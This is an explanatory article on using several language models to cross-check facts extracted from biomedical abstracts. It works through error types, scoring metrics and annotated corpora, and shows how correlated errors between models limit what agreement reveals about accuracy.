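# Cross-checking biomedical information extraction with several language models: how agreement relates to accuracy

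## What language models extract from abstracts and the errors they make

Biomedical information extraction turns the text of research papers into structured facts, such as which drug treats which disease or how many patients a trial enrolled. People can no longer extract these facts by hand as fast as papers are published. PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature, grows by more than 1.5 million articles a year (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026, *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*). Much automatic extraction starts from abstracts because they are short and free to read.

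A large language model can extract facts from abstracts by following written instructions, without special training. An *extractor* is a model together with its prompt, and a *panel* is a set of extractors run on the same abstracts. Any fact that at least one of them returns is a *candidate* until someone decides whether to accept it. Cross-checking relies on the observation that a candidate returned by several extractors is more often right than one returned by a single extractor. How reliable this pattern is depends on the mistakes that single extractors make.

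### Entities, relations and fields

An invented abstract might read, "We randomised 240 adults with chronic migraine to propranolol or placebo. Propranolol reduced headache days, but only in patients with aura. It raised blood levels of rizatriptan, another migraine drug, and three patients taking it developed bradycardia [a slow heartbeat]."

A *named entity* is a mention and its type, such as "bradycardia" labelled as a disease. A *relation* is two entities and the link between them, such as propranolol causing bradycardia. A *field* holds one value for the whole study, such as 240 for the number of patients randomised.

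*Fine-Tuning Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Creangă, Dinu and Gifu, 2024) describes relation extraction as finding the entities, working out whether the text connects them, and then assigning the connection to a category. Older programs recorded a link whenever two names appeared in the same sentence, so they made errors when the sentence denied a link. One example sentence in the paper's prompts reports that a gene variant, rs2075650, had no effect on longevity independent of the APOE gene. Both names appear in the sentence, but the correct answer is that the text denies an association.

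### Kinds of error

The migraine abstract gives an extractor plenty of room to go wrong.

| Error | What the extractor returns |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated fact | Propranolol causes insomnia (the abstract never mentions insomnia) |
| Mistyped fact | Propranolol *treats* bradycardia, in place of *causes* |
| Wrong boundary | "Migraine", where the full mention is "chronic migraine" |
| Reversed direction | Rizatriptan raises blood levels of propranolol |
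| Dropped condition | Propranolol reduces headache days (nothing about aura) |
| Omission | Nothing at all about bradycardia |

These types of error partly overlap. An extractor that drops the words about aura makes a broader claim than the text supports, which on a strict reading is also a hallucinated fact. Published hallucination rates differ partly because researchers disagree about whether to count such omissions as hallucinations. Ye and Mitchell (2026), in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER* (NER is named entity recognition, the finding and typing of mentions), also count cases where a model merges two neighbouring entities, such as marking "tacrolimus and prednisolone" as a single chemical.

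### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring an extractor requires a list of the facts it should have found. Human readers create this list, called the *reference standard*, by annotating the same texts.

Suppose the reference standard for an abstract contains ten facts, and an extractor returns eight, of which six match. *Precision* is the share of accepted facts that are right. With a single extractor, every returned fact counts as accepted, so precision is 6 out of 8, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of all the facts in the text that the extractor found, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. F1 is weighted towards the lower of the two, so an extractor scores poorly if it returns everything or only one safe fact.

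Now suppose that one of the two failures was "migraine" where the annotators had marked "chronic migraine". Exact matching counts this as two errors, a wrong fact and a missed one. A scorer who accepts overlapping boundaries counts seven matches, and F1 rises to 0.78 although the output is the same. F1 scores from two studies of the same abstracts may therefore not be comparable.

When facts fall into categories, there are two ways to average F1 scores. Micro-F1 pools all the facts, so common categories dominate the score. Macro-F1 averages the separate scores of the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

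### The annotated corpora

Five annotated collections of text, or corpora, recur in work on cross-checking. One of them, BC5CDR, consists of 1,500 PubMed abstracts in which annotators marked chemicals, diseases and the cases where a chemical causes a disease. According to *CD-REST*, which describes a system built for the corpus, they recorded each of these relations for the abstract as a whole, without marking the sentence that supports it. They also mapped the mentions to entries in MeSH, the vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine. This is a form of *normalisation*, which converts different wordings of the same thing to one form. It reduces the counts considerably. Those in *Sieve-based coreference resolution enhances semi-supervised learning model for chemical-induced disease relation extraction* add up to 15,935 mentions of chemicals but only 4,409 chemical identifiers.

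NCBI Disease covers only diseases. It has 793 abstracts with 6,892 mentions, and *Natural language processing pipelines to annotate BioC collections* reports that these mentions refer to 790 distinct disease concepts.

The other three corpora mark entities but not relations. BC2GM annotates genes and proteins in single sentences, so an extractor tested on it doesn't receive the rest of the abstract. JNLPBA annotates proteins, DNA, RNA, cell lines and cell types in abstracts. Assigning the correct entity type is hard in JNLPBA because a gene and its protein often share a name. CHEMDNER annotates chemicals and drugs in 10,000 abstracts.

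### How well single models do

General language models have been less accurate at identifying entities than much smaller specialised models. Ye and Mitchell tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, with up to ten worked examples in the prompt. The best F1 scores were 0.745 on NCBI Disease and 0.770 on BC5CDR, whereas BioLinkBERT, a small model trained on annotated abstracts from those datasets, scored 0.891 and 0.940. Newer general models probably do better than these five.

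The breakdown of errors on MedMentions, a corpus with 21 entity types and about 39,000 annotations in its test portion, is more useful than the totals. Llama 3.1, a small open model, missed 20,281 entities, while GPT-4o missed 5,651. But GPT-4o marked 9,855 stretches of text that the annotators had not marked, compared with 4,488 for Llama. When GPT-4o found the right stretch of text, it assigned the wrong type about one time in six.

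In relation extraction, models score highest on associations between gene variants and traits. Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*, gave each model a text, a variant and a trait, and asked whether the text reports an association, denies one or leaves the question open. OpenAI's o1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on single sentences and 0.82 on whole abstracts. Models did much worse at grading an association as weak, moderate or strong. A version of Gemini 2.0 Pro with extra training on the task scored highest, at 0.60, and o1 scored 0.38.

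The 0.82 looks better than it should for two reasons. The prompt had already named the variant and the trait, so there could be no errors in finding or delimiting entities. The corpus is also small, with only 483 sentences that contain both a variant and a trait.

Scores fall sharply when an extractor has to consider all the entities in an abstract and choose among many types of relation. Mraz and colleagues tested open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families on 400 PubMed abstracts, again supplying the entities and allowing eight relation types. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored a micro-F1 of 0.67 for recognising that two entities are connected, but 0.44 when the relation type also had to be right. PubMedBERT, a small model trained on annotated examples, scored 0.75 and 0.56 on the same two measures. The best language models did better on macro-F1, scoring 0.45 against PubMedBERT's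 0.38, because they handle rare relation types better.

The models tended to infer more than the text stated. They often returned a mechanism, such as one molecule binding another, where the annotators had marked only an association. When the prompt asked about one pair of entities at a time, they also inferred "A acts on C" from "A acts on B" and "B acts on C". Prompts that asked for all relations at once produced fewer false links but more omissions. Some of the apparent errors are defensible, since in at least one abstract the annotators chose "association" although the text explicitly states that one RNA binds another.

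Mraz and colleagues tested only models small enough to run on a single workstation, so the largest models may score higher than 0.44. They also did not score the direction of relations, so their study does not measure how often an extractor reverses one.

The evidence on dropped conditions is indirect, because it comes from paragraphs of full articles rather than abstracts. *CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collects statements, taken from 200 papers on prostate cancer genomics, that hold only under a stated condition. The paper illustrates the problem with a breast cancer finding, that having had two or more births lowers the risk only among carriers of a BRCA1 mutation. If the mutation is left out, the finding appears to apply to everyone. About 27% of the relations that GPT-5.4-mini recovered from the 200 papers lacked the right condition.

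In a second test, the models received a paragraph and a claim and judged whether the paragraph supported the claim. Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, was right on 92.9% of the claims that kept their condition but only 14.5% of those that had lost it. The correct verdict for claims without their condition was that the evidence was insufficient. An extractor may therefore fail to notice a missing condition even when it has the source text.

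### How often recent models hallucinate

Language models appear to invent information less often than they misread the text, at least when a template or fixed list constrains the answer. This evidence is indirect because none of the measurements was made on abstracts.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers had four models fill in a questionnaire on 24 full articles about a virus and breast cancer, then compared 75 free-text answers per model with the articles. They found no fabrications or distortions from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, two from Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven from GPT-5 Nano. Zero in 75 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, when asked about contradictions within a paper, GPT-5 invented or misread two and Gemini 2.5 Pro one. Omissions were far more common,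 with 64 to 68 per model, though most were minor.

Outside biomedicine, *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) describes an extractor, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that had to return a supporting passage with every relation it extracted from full climate science articles. For running text, between 0.6% and 1.4% of the passages could not be matched to the article, depending on how close a match the researchers required. With tables and figures included, the share rose to between 6% and 8%, partly because the model and the PDF conversion software read tables differently. Abstracts are running text, so the lower range is more relevant.

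Error rates rise when a model has to supply something from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to attach codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, to terms in hospital discharge summaries. Between 11% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US edition. Some of these were outdated or belonged to another country's edition, and others were made up.

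When the models chose from a short list of retrieved codes instead, they almost stopped producing non-existent codes, but their accuracy dropped. The F1 of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 23%. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to revise the reference standard, so their accuracy comparisons deserve caution. The share of non-existent codes does not depend on the reference standard, because anyone can look up whether a code exists. Looking codes up also makes these errors easy to catch, but it does not catch a real code for the wrong disease.

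### Faithful to the abstract, or true?

Every score so far measures faithfulness, meaning whether the abstract supports the extracted fact, not whether the fact is true. An extractor that adds insomnia to the migraine example makes an error because the abstract does not mention it, even though insomnia is a known side effect of propranolol. If the investigators randomised 204 patients but the abstract misprints the number as 240, an extractor that returns 240 has extracted the number correctly.

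Agreement between models can help show whether an extraction is faithful to the abstract. It cannot reveal a misprint in the abstract, a badly run trial or a finding that later studies overturn, because all the models read the same text.

Cross-checking has a human precedent with the same limit. In systematic reviews, which gather the available studies on a medical question, two reviewers commonly extract the data from each paper independently, compare their results and return to the text where they differ. Pairs of readers also annotated the corpora. Two annotators marked the entities in BC5CDR independently, and *A knowledge-poor approach to chemical-disease relation extraction* puts their agreement on the test abstracts at 96.31% for chemicals and 88.75% for diseases. For NCBI Disease, *DNorm*, which describes a program that normalises disease names, gives 87.5%. Trained annotators therefore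 disagreed on roughly one disease annotation in eight or nine.

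## Why agreement can predict accuracy and how shared errors limit it

Comparing the work of two human readers exposes errors because the readers make partly different mistakes. Comparing the extractions of several language models can expose errors in the same way, but only to the extent that the models' mistakes differ.

### Two independent extractors

Suppose that two extractors fill in the same field for a large set of abstracts. Each is right with probability p, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Both are then right on a share p² of the abstracts and both wrong on a share (1 − p)². When both are wrong they still may not agree, because they may give different wrong answers. If c is the probability that two wrong answers coincide, the share of agreed answers that are right is

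p² / (p² + c(1 − p)²)

Suppose two extractors each have accuracy p = 0.9 and make errors independently. On 1,000 abstracts, both are right on 810, both are wrong on 10, and they disagree on the other 180. A yes/no field has only one wrong answer (c = 1), so the extractors agree on all 10 joint mistakes, and 810 of their 820 agreed answers are right, a share of 0.988. A sample size can be wrong in many ways. If two wrong numbers coincide one time in ten (c = 0.1), the extractors agree on only one of the 10 joint mistakes, and the share rises to 0.999.

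Agreement on a sample size is therefore better evidence than agreement on a binary label, and the difference is larger for weaker extractors. At an extractor accuracy of p = 0.6, an agreed binary label is right 69% of the time and an agreed sample size 96%.

The value of c also depends on the text. If one extractor returns the number of patients screened and the other the number who finished the trial, their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. If the abstract gives the number screened in its first sentence and never clearly says how many were randomised, both may return the number screened, and c is close to 1. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Putting c = 0.42 into the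 formula gives 0.995 at p = 0.9.

For yes/no fields, the average of 0.988 can hide a much lower accuracy for agreed "yes" answers, which people usually use to build databases. Suppose that only 5% of the drug–disease pairs in a set of abstracts are causal, and that each extractor is right 90% of the time on both causal and non-causal pairs. An agreed "no" is then right more than 99.9% of the time, but an agreed "yes" is right only 81% of the time, because there are far more non-causal pairs that could be wrongly marked "yes".

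### Adding shared errors

The calculation so far assumed that the extractors' errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for two models that judge claims true or false. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, they are wrong together on a share

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

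Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of answers if their errors are independent, and on 5% if they overlap completely. For two extractors that are each right 90% of the time on a yes/no field, an error correlation of 0.3 raises the share of answers both get wrong from 1% to 3.7% and lowers the accuracy of their agreed answers from 98.8% to 95.8%.

With more than two models, it helps to separate the items that every model gets wrong from the rest. A *shared error* is the same wrong answer given by several models. Suppose that every model gives the same wrong answer on 5% of items, that errors on the other items are independent, and that each model's overall accuracy is still 0.9. All the correct answers come from the other 95% of items, so each model's accuracy there is 0.9/0.95, or 0.947. All n models are right on a share 0.95 × 0.947ⁿ of the items. The table gives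 the results per 1,000 items, with c = 0.1 for the independent errors.

| Models | All right | All give the same wrong answer | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 853 | 50 | 94.4% |
| 5 | 725 | 50 | 93.5% |
| 8 | 616 | 50 | 92.5% |

The second model is a real help, since it exposes nearly all the independent errors of the first. After that there is almost nothing left for unanimity to remove except correct answers. Each further model has its own occasional lapses, and every lapse breaks up a unanimous answer that was right. The 50 shared errors stay where they are, so they make up a growing part of a shrinking total. (On a yes/no field the figure for two models is 94.2%, and the other two do not change.)

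Accepting an answer when at least five of the eight models agree avoids most of the loss. The panel then answers nearly every item and is right on 95.0% of them. Counting votes cannot raise accuracy above 95%, because all eight models always agree on the shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same division into shared and independent errors and proves a more general limit. If a system always returns one of its models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the share of items that every model gets wrong.

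In the example, exactly seven of the eight models agree on about 274 of the 1,000 items, and virtually all of those answers are right, so, oddly, seven votes are better evidence than eight. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, then ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. A long run of identical answers makes it more likely that the procedure is flawed.

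For language models, this reversal depends on shared errors always affecting the whole panel. In practice, they often affect only some of the models, and unanimous answers are then still the most likely to be right. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from a task outside biomedicine. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for majority answers when at least one model dissented.

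Agreement was informative, but much less so than if the models had erred independently. Kohli estimates that nine independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers, but the actual figure was 9.1%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22, which a check for disagreement would have flagged.

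### Effective votes

A common way to express the overlap between models is to ask how many independent ones would be worth as much. Score each model's answer to an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Averaging n independent scores divides their variance by n. If every pair of models has an error correlation of r, the variance of the average is instead (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single model. The number of independent models with the same variance, or the number of *effective votes*, is

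n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of n models have an average correlation of r, the models count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. Eight models with r = 0.3 therefore count as about 2.6. More models with the same correlation add little, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 in this case. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 and counted as 2.2.

The formula comes from survey sampling. The idea behind it also appears in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, where Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

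Effective votes are useful for comparing panels, but they do not measure how reliable an agreed answer is. In the example with 5% shared errors, r is 0.47 and the eight models count as 1.9 effective votes. Two independent extractors would be right on 98.8% of their agreed yes/no answers, compared with 92.5% for the eight models.

Because r describes pairs of models, it does not determine how a larger group behaves. For example, three models might each get 10 of 100 yes/no items wrong, with every pair wrong together on 4, which gives r = 0.33 and 1.8 effective votes. If those 4 items are the same for all three pairs, the models are unanimous and wrong on 4 items, and a majority vote is wrong on the same 4. If each pair has its own 4 items, all three models are never wrong together, so every unanimous answer is right, but the majority is wrong on 12 items, which is worse than any single model.

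Chen proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice, although the evidence is again indirect. All 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. A panel can also become more accurate without a measurable change in its effective votes. This happened in an experiment in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) that replaced one of seven model judges with a separate check of the answers. All the gains came on items where a single vote could decide the result.

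### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that larger panels are more accurate goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group with an odd number of members who choose between two answers by majority vote. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. When each voter is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time in a group of three, 99.1% in a group of five and 99.9% in a group of nine.

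Language models easily satisfy the accuracy condition in many extraction tasks, but the independence assumption fails, even when the extractors run separately without access to one another's outputs. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that voters who don't influence one another can still err together if something else influences them all, such as the same evidence or the same way of interpreting it. Extractors read the same abstract, often with the same prompt, and their training has much in common.

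Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what happens to the theorem when jurors independently interpret the same body of evidence. Adding jurors cancels out individual misinterpretations but cannot correct for misleading evidence, so the jury's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and extra jurors don't help because they all see the same hair.

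A misprint in an abstract is misleading evidence of this kind, but a model that copies it faithfully has not made an extraction error. Shared extraction errors come from passages that most models misread in the same way. Dietrich and List exclude such passages by assuming that each juror is more likely than not to interpret any given body of evidence correctly. *Jury Theorems* describes a later version that instead allows for cases in which most voters are likely to be wrong. Majority accuracy then levels off below 100%, as in the example with shared errors, where the limit is 95%.

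### Differences in difficulty

The example divided items into those that every model gets wrong in the same way and those that are all equally easy. Real abstracts vary more gradually in difficulty, and this variation alone is enough to make errors correlated. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied a similar problem at NASA, where engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

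Suppose two extractors are each right 99% of the time on the easy four-fifths of yes/no items and 54% of the time on the hard fifth, which again makes 90% overall. Their errors are independent within each group but have a correlation of 0.36 over all items, and agreed answers are right 95.2% of the time. That average is of little use for any particular abstract, since agreed answers are almost always right on easy items but right only 58% of the time on hard ones.

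Adding models does help here. When five models agree, they are right 99.5% of the time, because five models that are nearly guessing on a hard item will usually disagree. The effect of enlarging a panel therefore depends on whether difficult abstracts lead the models to different answers or to the same wrong one. In Kohli's data, difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

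### Omissions

All the calculations above assume that every model answers every question. That is true for a field such as sample size, but when the task is to list all the relations in an abstract, a model can leave some out. An omission is hard to interpret because the model may have rejected the relation or missed it. If three of eight models return a relation, the other five have not necessarily rejected it.

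Requiring agreement also discards true facts that one extractor misses. For example, if an abstract has ten true facts and twenty plausible false ones, an extractor that finds each true fact with probability 0.6 and returns each false one with probability 0.1 will return six true facts and two false ones on average. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. If two such extractors work independently and only candidates that both return are accepted, precision rises to 0.95 but recall falls to 0.36. Accepting candidates that either one returns lowers precision to 0.69 and raises recall to 0.84, compared with a single extractor.

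All the models may also fail together more often on open-ended tasks. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 graduate-level science questions, the share that all the models got wrong rose from about zero to 12.7%. Some of those wrong answers presumably differed, so comparing the outputs would expose them, but comparison can't reveal a fact that every extractor omits. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, looked for such omissions in company filings, which provide only indirect evidence about extraction from abstracts. When all four models reported that a filing had no loan condition of a particular kind, they were wrong about one time in twenty.

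## Choosing models that make different errors

The second member of a panel is useful when it is right on abstracts where the first is wrong. A different model usually exposes more mistakes than a second run of the same model with the same prompt, though it takes more work to set up.

### One model five times, or five models once

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, compared the two approaches on the same task. Their evidence is indirect because the models read full articles. The ten articles were about brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory. For each article, seven models answered 23 yes/no questions about whether it reported details that published guidelines recommend reporting, such as how many organoids the researchers sampled from each batch.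 Every model answered every question five times. Two reviewers with PhD-level training answered the same questions and agreed on 182 of 230 (79%).

A majority vote over five runs of one model matched the reviewers' shared answer 89.2% of the time. A vote over three different models, run once each, did better with fewer runs, matching it 92.1% of the time. A vote over five models matched it 93.3% of the time. The 4.1-point gap between five models and five runs of one model is only seven or eight of the 182 judgements, so its size is uncertain.

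Each model had also written its own prompt, so the mixed panels varied both prompts and models, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Kohli found that rewording the prompt for all nine models in a panel left their average error correlation at 0.39, which suggests that wording matters less than the model. But Kohli never gave members of the same panel different prompts.

Chen compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models on tasks other than extraction. Errors in the repeated answers had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for errors by six different models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, five runs of one model are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, and five different models to 1.9. Three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, where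 the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

### Random slips and settled mistakes

Repeated runs differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 80% of runs, the majority answer from five runs is right 94% of the time. If it answers correctly in only 30% of runs, the majority is right just 16% of the time. Voting over repeated runs favors the model's usual answer, so it corrects occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more common, and it cannot correct a mistake the model makes in every run.

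Romanov and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in a second task, again on full articles. Seven models each made five runs, extracting measurements of calcium binding to troponin, a heart muscle protein, from 18 articles. Across models, 76.4% of the values were right in every run, 4.4% were wrong in every run, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others.

Models whose answers varied more between runs gained more from voting. Kimi K2.6 averaged 82.5% over its five runs and reached 89.0% when a value counted as right if at least three runs got it right. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 91.4% to 91.2%.

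A model can give the same wrong answer almost every time it is asked. In an extreme example from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), GPT-4o answered nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each without seeing the passages that contained the answers. On three questions, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Because the model had nothing to read, the result is weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur in extraction.

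Ding (2026) found a similar result in a larger audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which collected 50 answers at a time from models in the GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on 77% of the questions it was given, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options, a source of error that open extraction does not have. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions tested.

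The largest example of repeated sampling on biomedical abstracts is MedKGent (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system that builds a database of medical relations. It used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 10,014,314 PubMed abstracts. After a separate program marked the entities, the model processed each abstract 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. Each relation's confidence score was the share of runs that returned it, and Zhang and colleagues discarded relations that scored below 0.6.

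Two experts checked 2,767 of the remaining relations, all of which the model had returned in at least 30 of its 50 runs. Each expert judged a little over 86% of them correct or likely correct, so roughly one in seven failed the check despite appearing in most runs.

MedKGent also raises the score when the same relation appears in another abstract. Scores s and s′ combine to give 1 − (1 − s)(1 − s′), so 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.97. The formula treats the two readings as independent evidence, but a model that habitually turns "associated with" into "causes" will do so in both abstracts, and the score of the wrong relation will rise. Zhang and colleagues list consensus between different models as further work that is needed.

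Disagreement between repeated runs of the same model is still a useful sign that an answer is less reliable. In the organoid task, a model's majority answer matched the reviewers 93.2% of the time when all five runs agreed, 65.0% when they split four to one, and 55.2% when they split three to two.

### Overlap between models from different makers

Choosing models from different companies is a common, simple way to try to vary a panel. Most evidence on whether this works comes from question answering and classification, so it applies only indirectly to extraction.

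Kim and colleagues studied answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 349 models and the other by 71, and 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. In the 71-model set, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Having the same developer raised this rate by about 2 percentage points in that set and by nearly 7 points in the 349-model set, where having the same base architecture added about 8 points more.

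The most accurate models are the obvious candidates for a panel, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer was about 14 points higher on the smaller set and 5 points higher on the larger one. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models are different. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

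On Kohli's sentence-comparison task, pairs of models from the same maker had an error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different makers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different makers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven makers made the panel slightly less varied, because the best models failed on the same difficult items. Chen's results were similar. On a mixture of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same maker and 0.46 for models from different makers, and the gap almost disappeared on a harder set of questions.

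Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would produce. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 questions and chose the same wrong option on 6, which could be chance.

The benefit of pairing models from different makers can be small even when it lowers the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true/false claims, taking each model's verdict from its internal activations instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

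The earlier formula for joint errors explains why. Suppose an extractor gets 10% of yes/no items wrong. If its partner is equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of items. If the partner instead gets 15% wrong and the correlation is only 0.26, both are wrong on 4.3%, because the partner's higher error rate cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

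Weak models reduce accuracy more when the panel decides by majority vote. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On the harder questions, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

### Overlap in extraction tasks

Two studies of full articles show how much models overlap when they extract data. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each filled in 48 fields for eight articles on repeat knee-ligament surgery in children. A surgical resident graded the answers against a human extraction. The table shows how many fields received each combination of grades.

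| | Gemini right | Gemini partly right | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT right | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT partly right | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT wrong | 9 | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 fell short of fully right on 56 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 58. If their errors were independent, both would have fallen short on about 8 fields, but they did so on 45. The error correlation is 0.75, close to the figure Chen found for one model answering repeatedly. (The paper says that at least one model was fully right on 365 fields, but its own counts add up to 339.)

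Strict grading accounts for some of this overlap. For example, an answer that gave a mean but left out the range counted as only partly right, and the two models often left out the same details. If only plainly wrong answers are counted, GPT-5.2 had 25 and Gemini had 21, and both were wrong on 15 fields. The correlation is then 0.63, which is still high. The counts do not show how many of those 15 pairs of wrong answers were identical.

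In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models extract 22 items from each of 91 articles on artificial intelligence in brain imaging. Agreement among the models was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including the expert reference in the comparison lowered agreement to 0.30. The drop fits with the models sharing errors, although part of it arose because the experts had written some categories in a different format.

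### Measuring joint errors on a labelled sample

Published correlations vary too much between tasks to show which two models will work well together on a particular set of abstracts. Anyone building a panel can measure this directly by running every candidate model, with its intended prompt, on a sample of abstracts like those the panel will read, in which the correct facts are already marked.

The natural first choice is the most accurate model the budget allows, here called A. In an invented example, A fills in five fields for each of 100 labelled abstracts and gets 50 of the 500 answers wrong. The table compares four possible partners for A, including a second run of A itself. Two extractors count as disagreeing whenever their answers differ, even if both are wrong.

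| Partner for A | Wrong answers | Right where A is wrong | Same wrong answer as A | Disagreements with A | Agreed answers that are right | Price per 1,000 abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, run again | 50 | 8 | 40 | 18 | 91.7% | $8 |
| B, same maker | 45 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 93.6% | $8 |
| C, different maker | 50 | 30 | 12 | 68 | 97.2% | $8 |
| D, small and cheap | 90 | 25 | 10 | 105 | 97.5% | $1 |

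B is the most accurate candidate, but it repeats 30 of A's 50 errors, so those go undetected. C is no more accurate than A, but it leaves only 12 of A's errors undetected. D detects about as many of A's errors as C does, at an eighth of the price, because most of its many errors differ from A's.

The choice between C and D depends on what happens to the disagreements. Over 1,000 abstracts, D saves $7 but produces 370 more fields on which the models disagree. Checking them at a minute each would take someone about six hours. If the panel leaves those fields blank instead, D is a reasonable choice, filling in 79% of the fields compared with 86% for C.

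The fees in Vivekanantha and colleagues' study were also small, at $1.97 for GPT-5.2 and $1.25 for Gemini to process the eight articles. Gemini was fully right on 11 fields where GPT-5.2 was not, so its fee came to about 11 cents for each of those fields, plus the time needed to find out which model was right. Fees matter more on very large collections. At $8 per 1,000 abstracts, a second model would add about $80,000 to a project the size of MedKGent.

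For lists of relations, the table needs separate counts of the true relations that only the new extractor finds and the false ones that both extractors return. A separate table for each kind of field also helps. *From API to Action* compared four models on reports of brain-stimulation trials in Parkinson's disease. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini-high were strongest on numbers, while Llama 4 Maverick was consistent on categories but diverged from the others on timing. This evidence is also indirect, since the models worked from trial reports.

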